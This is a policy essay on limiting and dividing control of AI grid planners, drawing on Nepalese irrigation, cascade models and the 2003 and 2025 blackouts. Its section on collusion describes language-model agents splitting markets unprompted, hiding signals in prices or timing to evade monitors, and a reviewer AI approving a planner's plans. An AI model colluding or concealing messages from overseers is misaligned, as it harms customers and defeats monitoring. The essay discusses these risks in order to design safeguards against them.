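A narrow mandate can make a planner ignore the harm it does elsewhere. Suppose a planner for one district sends power over a neighbour's line, which prevents 10 hours of outages in its own district but overloads the line and causes 15 hours of outages next door. The territorial order at the start of this section prevents such overloads by capping the flow across the border. The planner needs only a number from the neighbour, not authority over its equipment. Such caps work for spillovers that somebody has already identified.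 To find others, a utility could commission forecasts for the whole region from a system that has no access to switches.

Some gains do require central authority over a wide area. In the PJM example, dispatching two towns' power stations together cut the cost of generating their electricity by 30%. Confining a planner to one town would give up that saving. A mandate like PJM's seems a better compromise, because it covers a wide territory but tightly limits which matters the planner can decide and what means it can use.

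Narrow systems can also add up to a broad one. One agent might forecast faults, a second choose which districts to disconnect and a third operate the switches, each within its own permissions. Together they would do the work of a planner with a broad mandate, perhaps without anyone deciding to create one. Applying AuthorityLens to all three at once would show that they can disconnect a district without human involvement. A utility could then require human approval at one step.

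Checking one action at a time cannot reveal some violations. Suppose a utility forbids its planner to favour towns that buy electricity from the utility. The planner may otherwise reconnect towns in any order, so no single delay breaks a rule. An auditor could detect favouritism only by comparing cases that are alike except for the supplier. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this kind if it checks each action separately and never raises a false alarm. None of the six safety tools the paper surveys compares cases, though a regulator with complete logs could do so afterwards.

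The hardest problem may be keeping a mandate narrow. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access over time, even if organizations are careful at first. A limit's drawbacks are also easier to see than its benefits. Suppose that requiring a crew's approval delays 50 repairs a year by ten minutes each, leaving 1,000 customers without power for that extra time. The delays add up to about 8,300 customer-hours a year. Suppose the rule also has a 5% chance each year of stopping an error that would black out 500,000 customers for two days. On average, it prevents 1.2 million customer-hours of outages a year. But there is a 60% chance that the rule will stop no such error in its first ten years, and the utility's managers may by then see it as a waste of time.

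A limit is more likely to last if the organization it restrains cannot change it alone. Congress set the Tennessee Valley Authority's territorial limit, which has largely held, while Moses himself drafted the amendments that removed Triborough's end date. A utility could likewise need its regulator's approval to expand a planner's permissions. Emergencies need a faster procedure. For example, a control-room engineer could immediately grant an extension that ends automatically after 24 hours. If the utility needs the same extension after every storm, it should have to ask the regulator for a permanent change and publish its reasons.

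## Dividing control as a safeguard

A planner with a narrow mandate may still be the only party that can decide the matters within it. Another safeguard is to divide control, so that several parties have to agree or can act independently. They can divide at least four things: ownership of the equipment, its operation, information about it, and the right to veto decisions. Suppose forty utilities share a planner and divide only one of these.

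| Divided | What each utility has | What stays central |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Its own switches | The planner sends the orders that open and close them |
| Operation | A control room that works its own switches | Every control room relies on the planner's forecasts |
| Information | All the outage data | Only the planner can act on the data |
| Veto | The right to refuse an order | Only the planner can propose one |

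A network can therefore be divided in one respect and centralized in another. PJM's network, for example, combines divided ownership with central dispatch. Ownership is the easiest of the four to check in public records, but ownership alone doesn't let a utility refuse an order or notice that the order is wrong.

### Irrigation canals in Nepal

Some of the best field evidence on local control comes from irrigation. Farmers in Nepal built and run many of the country's canals, and a government department runs others. Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* describes a comparison of 183 farmer-managed systems with 48 agency-managed ones. She and her colleagues compared the systems' physical condition, how much water reached the far end of the canal, and how intensively farmers could crop the land. The farmers' systems generally did better on all three, although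 most of the agency's had steel gates and cement-lined canals.

The gap was especially wide at the tail end, where water runs out first. There, 53% of farmer-managed systems delivered enough water predictably, compared with 11% of agency-managed ones. If those percentages cover the whole sample, that is about 97 of 183 systems and five of 48. Regmi, who reviewed this research, reports that farmers who ran their own canals also followed the rules more often and trusted each other nearly twice as much.

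John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which funded part of the work, worried that farmers' canals might do better because they were smaller. The gap remained after the researchers added larger farmer-managed systems and smaller agency-managed ones, and after they controlled for slope and other physical features.

Those controls can't rule out every difference. The agency may have taken on places where farmers had failed to organize, and some farmers' canals may have failed before anyone could count them. The river also affects yields, so higher yields don't always mean that farmers are better organized. In the district of Chitwan, Regmi found that canals on gentle rivers that flow all year had better infrastructure and higher yields than canals on steep, seasonal rivers, although farmers on the steep rivers were better at following their rules.

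Ostrom's explanation for the tail-end gap is more useful for thinking about AI than the gap itself. Farmers have to rebuild a simple dam of mud and wood often, and those near the river need the labour of those at the far end, who can therefore insist on a fair share of the water. A permanent dam removes most of that work, so the farmers near the river can water their fields first. Lined canals, by contrast, were associated with better performance, because they carry more water to the far end. So modern equipment did harm only where it meant that the farmers near the river no longer needed the others.

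An AI planner could have the same effect on a grid. If the planner made a town's repair crew unnecessary, the town might keep its seat on the utilities' joint committee but lose its main source of influence there.

Regmi also describes a project in the Dang district that replaced five farmer-run irrigation systems with one modern system. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old systems' water managers. All five villages had received enough water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

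Handing control back is harder than leaving it in place. The International Water Management Institute reviewed 108 cases, from 20 Asian countries, in which governments handed irrigation over to its users or involved them in running it. According to the institute's *Cooperation by water users*, 42 succeeded and 66 brought no overall improvement. Only about 14% of the studies compared results both before and after the change and with and without it, so the successes may have had other causes. The institute attributes the failures mainly to governments giving communities responsibility without enough power or money. *Re-visiting what we know about Irrigation Management Transfer* (Senanayake, Mukherji and Giordano, 2015) also describes the effectiveness of these programmes as contested.

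The Nepal studies compare local groups with a distant agency, and each local group still makes joint decisions for its whole canal. The studies support keeping control near the people who use the water, but provide little evidence on whether many groups can coordinate across a system as tightly coupled as a national grid.

### How failures spread and how islands contain them

Engineers have a different reason to divide a network, which is to stop a local failure from spreading. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each power station depends on one communications node, which depends on that station for electricity.

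If a storm destroys a few power stations, the communications nodes they supply fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the rest of the communications network, so the power stations that depend on the isolated nodes also shut down, which may isolate still more stations. The failures stop spreading when the surviving parts of both networks remain connected, or when no large part of either is left.

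A system of two randomly wired networks in which each node has k links on average collapses if the share of nodes that survive the initial failure is below 2.4554/k. For a single network of this kind, the threshold is 1/k.

| Average links per node | Initial loss that destroys a single network | Initial loss that destroys two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% |
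| 10 | 90% | 75% |

The collapse is also abrupt. With four links per node, about 31% of the nodes are still working together just above the threshold, and almost none just below it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, don't give the same protection to interdependent networks. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, as when a regional control centre gets its electricity from one minor substation.

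The model tracks connections and leaves out how electricity flows, so its percentages don't apply directly to real grids. It also treats every fragment that loses contact with the main network as failed, but engineers can design fragments of a real grid to run alone, which they call islanding. An island needs its own generation, its own controls, and a way to match supply to demand within seconds. A region that uses 1,000 megawatts and imports 400 of them has to disconnect up to 40% of its demand as soon as it separates, unless its own power stations have spare capacity.

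Permanent separation would be a poor way to get this protection. Suppose each of ten districts runs short of local generation on 20 days in every 1,000, independently of the others. If the districts are connected, neighbours can always cover the shortage, but on one day in 1,000 a failure spreads through the grid and blacks out all ten.

| Arrangement | District blackouts per year |
|---|---|
| Ten permanently separate districts | 73 |
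| One connected grid that cannot split | 3.7 |
| One connected grid that splits when a failure starts to spread | 0.4 |

The third arrangement does best because the districts share power on ordinary days and separate only in an emergency. It also gives each district some independence from whoever runs the whole grid, since a district that can run alone for a day can refuse an order without losing power. But local generation and regular practice cost money, and a planner that minimized ordinary running costs might recommend cutting both.

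### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The power cut began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The task force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how trees brought down three of FirstEnergy's main high-voltage lines. The company's alarm and monitoring systems had also failed, so its operators did not realize how bad the situation was.

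A regional coordinator called MISO oversaw 37 areas, including FirstEnergy, that each balanced their own supply and demand. MISO had less authority over its members than PJM, the coordinator just to the south, had over its own. MISO's computer model of the grid also lacked live data from a line belonging to another Ohio utility. The boundary between the two coordinators included 18 places where one balancing area met another. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by the industry's reliability council, NERC, lists ineffective communication and operators' inability to visualize events among the factors this blackout shared with earlier ones.

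This is strong evidence for sharing information but weaker evidence for putting one party in charge, because FirstEnergy alone managed its alarms and the trees along its lines, and it neglected both. The regional council never independently reviewed FirstEnergy's voltage limits, as it should have, and NERC had no power to enforce its own standards. The task force thought that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Different companies could still operate their own lines under such standards while sharing a live picture of the grid.

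Québec kept almost all of its power that day. Nearly all of its links to its neighbours use direct current, which passes on sudden disturbances less readily than alternating current. But the task force notes that these links cannot provide instant help when a generator fails.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators carried out the official investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concluded that no single cause explained the blackout, which was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

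Voltage rises when equipment on a grid absorbs too little reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that supports voltage but does no useful work. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high. Shortly before 12:33, several plants reduced their output and voltage began to rise. A transformer near Granada then disconnected automatically, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected within about twenty seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

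Spain already had a central operator for its high-voltage grid, so supporters of central control cannot blame this on the lack of one. Digital Substation reports that grid operators had jointly calculated that morning that the system could survive the loss of any single component. The Spanish operator also had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect it by hand, and only about 58% of it was in use at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier because voltage was briefly low. Measures that the Spanish and French operators took to calm swings in the grid had then pushed voltage up.

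But the local decisions made matters worse. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the official requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) adds that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief surge to pass. Disconnecting may have protected a plant's own equipment, but it raised the voltage for every plant still running. Conventional power stations also faced no penalty for giving too little voltage support, even though this affected other plants. Neither national nor local grid operators could monitor most small rooftop solar systems, some of which also switched themselves off.

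The rest of Europe had no disturbance, apart from a small area of France. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) credits protective devices with stopping the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into the continent. But separation did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Their emergency plans could disconnect customers when generation ran short, but had no good way to handle a rapid rise in voltage. Engineers later tried and failed to restart several regions as islands, including Galicia and Andalusia, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

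The experts recommended a mixture of central and local measures. Power plants should adjust to voltage automatically wherever possible, within one voltage range for the whole continent. Grid operators should automate the equipment that staff had connected by hand, share more data, and check plants' protection settings. The experts also suggested exploring central or zone-based voltage control. Most of these measures combine common rules with fast local action, and an AI planner could help design them without operating the equipment. However, automating the central equipment would give the centre a larger role, so the evidence does not favour local control alone.

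### Forty utilities with one model

Spain's wind and solar plants had many owners, but they responded similarly to the changing voltage because they followed the same rule. According to Power Magazine, several conventional stations also seemed to use their manufacturers' default settings. Forty utilities that install the same AI model could likewise act as a single centre of control, a problem that *The Delegation Dilemma* raises.

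Shared errors also weaken votes and vetoes. Suppose a line opens only if at least two of three AI planners vote to open it, and each planner is wrong in 10% of storms. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of storms. If all three run the same model and always make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10%, so the second and third planners don't reduce errors at all. If the planners make identical decisions in a random half of storms and err independently in the other half, the majority is wrong in 6.4%.

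Buying planners from different vendors helps only if the models fail in different situations, and models with similar training may not. Utilities could test this by running the planners on the same 100 past storms and counting the storms in which both fail. Two planners that each fail in ten storms should fail together in about one if their errors are independent. If they fail together in eight, the second is a poor check on the first, even if it performs well overall.

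Using different models also has drawbacks. Two controllers may respond to the same fault in conflicting ways, and engineers have more systems to learn. Utilities could reduce these problems by agreeing on common data formats and on limits for power flows between districts, while still choosing their own models.

Relying on a single supplier is risky even if the planner makes no errors. A vendor that serves all forty utilities could raise its prices, stop supporting a feature that lets crews override the planner, or change the planner's behaviour with an update. It could do this while the utilities still owned and formally operated their equipment. A government that wanted control of all forty could pressure one company instead of forty boards.

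Staggered updates would limit some of this. If the vendor could update only two utilities a week, a fault that took three days to appear would affect two of them instead of forty before anyone noticed. To protect itself against the vendor, each utility would also need its own copy of its data and a second system that its staff already know how to use.

### When independent agents collude

Agents that behave independently may still learn to cooperate to everyone else's detriment. Suppose two companies supply a town with electricity and their power stations cost nothing to run. The price in dollars per megawatt-hour is 120 minus their total output in megawatts. If each company maximizes its own income given what the other produces, each produces 40 megawatts and earns $1,600 an hour. If both cut output to 30 megawatts, the price rises from $40 to $60 and each earns $1,800 an hour, while customers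 pay 50% more per unit and get 25% less electricity.

Either company could earn $2,025 for one round by producing 45 while the other holds back. But if the other company then returns to 40 for good, the cheater earns $200 less in every later round than if both had kept holding back. So holding back is worthwhile if each company values the next round at least 53% as much as the current one. With ten companies, the figure rises only to 75%. AI agents that set their output every five minutes would have little reason to value the next round less than the current one, so dividing a market among more of them may not be enough to prevent them from holding back output.

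*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents divided up markets or reduced competition without being told to. It also cites work on agents that hide messages in ordinary outputs, such as patterns in prices or timing. An auditor who examined one of these agents alone might find it doing exactly what its owner asked.

An AI system that reviews a planner's decisions could fail to act as a check on it. If the utility rewards both for fast repairs, the reviewer has a reason to approve whatever the planner proposes, even without a secret agreement between them. The remedy is to reward the reviewer for catching errors, perhaps by giving it a few deliberately bad plans each week and recording how many it rejects.

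### Institutions for many agents

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training individual models will not prevent such outcomes and that agents also need institutions around them. They mainly propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how reviewers record and examine evidence. Monitors watch the agents while they work, and rewards and sanctions make following the rules the agents' best choice.

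How well this works depends on how often the monitor detects collusion. In the two-company example, collusion earns each company an extra $200 a round. A fine has to exceed $4,000 to make it unprofitable if the monitor catches it in 5% of rounds, and $20,000 if the agents hide their signals well enough to cut detection to 1%. Spain had rules on voltage support but no financial penalty for breaking them, so even a modest fine might have been an improvement.

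An AI agent's owner pays its fines, however, and the agent's behaviour changes only if the owner retrains it, rewrites its instructions, or has already told it to count fines as a cost. Suspending the agent's permissions is more direct. But a utility may be unable to suspend a planner it needs to keep the power on, so the threat of suspension is credible only if the utility has a substitute ready.

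The larger difficulty is deciding who may edit the graph. A party that could change it alone would decide what every agent may do, which would centralize control. For forty utilities, a safer rule would require both the regulator and most of the utilities to approve any change, and would make a log of every change public.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks on a larger scale. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and call for a federal, polycentric system in which the four check one another. They claim that some AI systems already exercise power, not that they are persons. They distinguish economic, epistemic (power over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical power. This distinction is useful because a planner that cannot open any switches may still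 control the outage forecasts that everyone relies on.

Their proposal is largely conceptual, and separating branches did not reliably reduce abuse in the simulated governments described earlier, which gives some reason for caution. Calling AI an actor could also draw attention away from whoever directs it. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that regulators tend to intervene only after designers have made the most important choices. If a regulator reviews a planner after forty utilities have closed their control rooms, it has very few options left.

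### What makes a veto count

Dividing control can delay decisions, which matters more when they are urgent. In Spain the decisive events took seconds, so neither a committee nor a central engineer could have approved each action. At that speed, the parties have to agree on rules in advance and let automatic equipment apply them. Other emergencies are slower. NERC's rules in 2003 allowed 30 minutes to readjust the grid after a failure, which is long enough for a coordinator to give an order and a local engineer to object. Decisions to close control rooms or remove manual switches take years, so a delay of a few months does little harm. These decisions also do the most to make central control permanent, so local vetoes matter most for them.

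A local veto can still harm neighbouring areas. A town might refuse to disconnect some of its customers even though disconnecting them would prevent a much larger blackout next door. Tolls solve a similar problem on roads, and charging for the harm done to neighbours could work here if someone can estimate that harm in advance. Where the danger is too sudden or too large for a charge, the utilities can agree beforehand on a few orders that nobody may refuse, with a review after each use.

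For the remaining decisions, a veto limits the planner only if a utility can withstand the consequences of using it. A town that would lose power by refusing will probably agree to almost anything. To be able to refuse, it needs enough local generation to supply at least its hospital and water pumps, and staff who can run the network without the planner. It also needs funding for this role, or it could end up like the farmers who were given duties without money in the irrigation transfers. Similarly, the ability to leave is of little use if the contract takes twenty years to end or if the only other supplier uses the same model.

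The town also needs to know when to refuse. If all its figures come from the planner, it can object only to mistakes that the planner has revealed. In Flint, tests independent of the officials in charge helped residents get their water supply changed. A town utility would need some sensors of its own for the same reason.

Finally, the planner and its owner must not be able to abolish the veto or make the town unnecessary. Protecting the veto requires a rule that only the regulator or the towns can change. Keeping the town necessary is harder, because every improvement that saves a town's labour also weakens its position, as the permanent dams did in Nepal. The Iberian investigators recommended realistic tests, at least every three years, of restarting power stations and running isolated sections of the grid. Utilities could add a day to each test when every district runs its own network with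 the planner switched off, and publish which districts failed.
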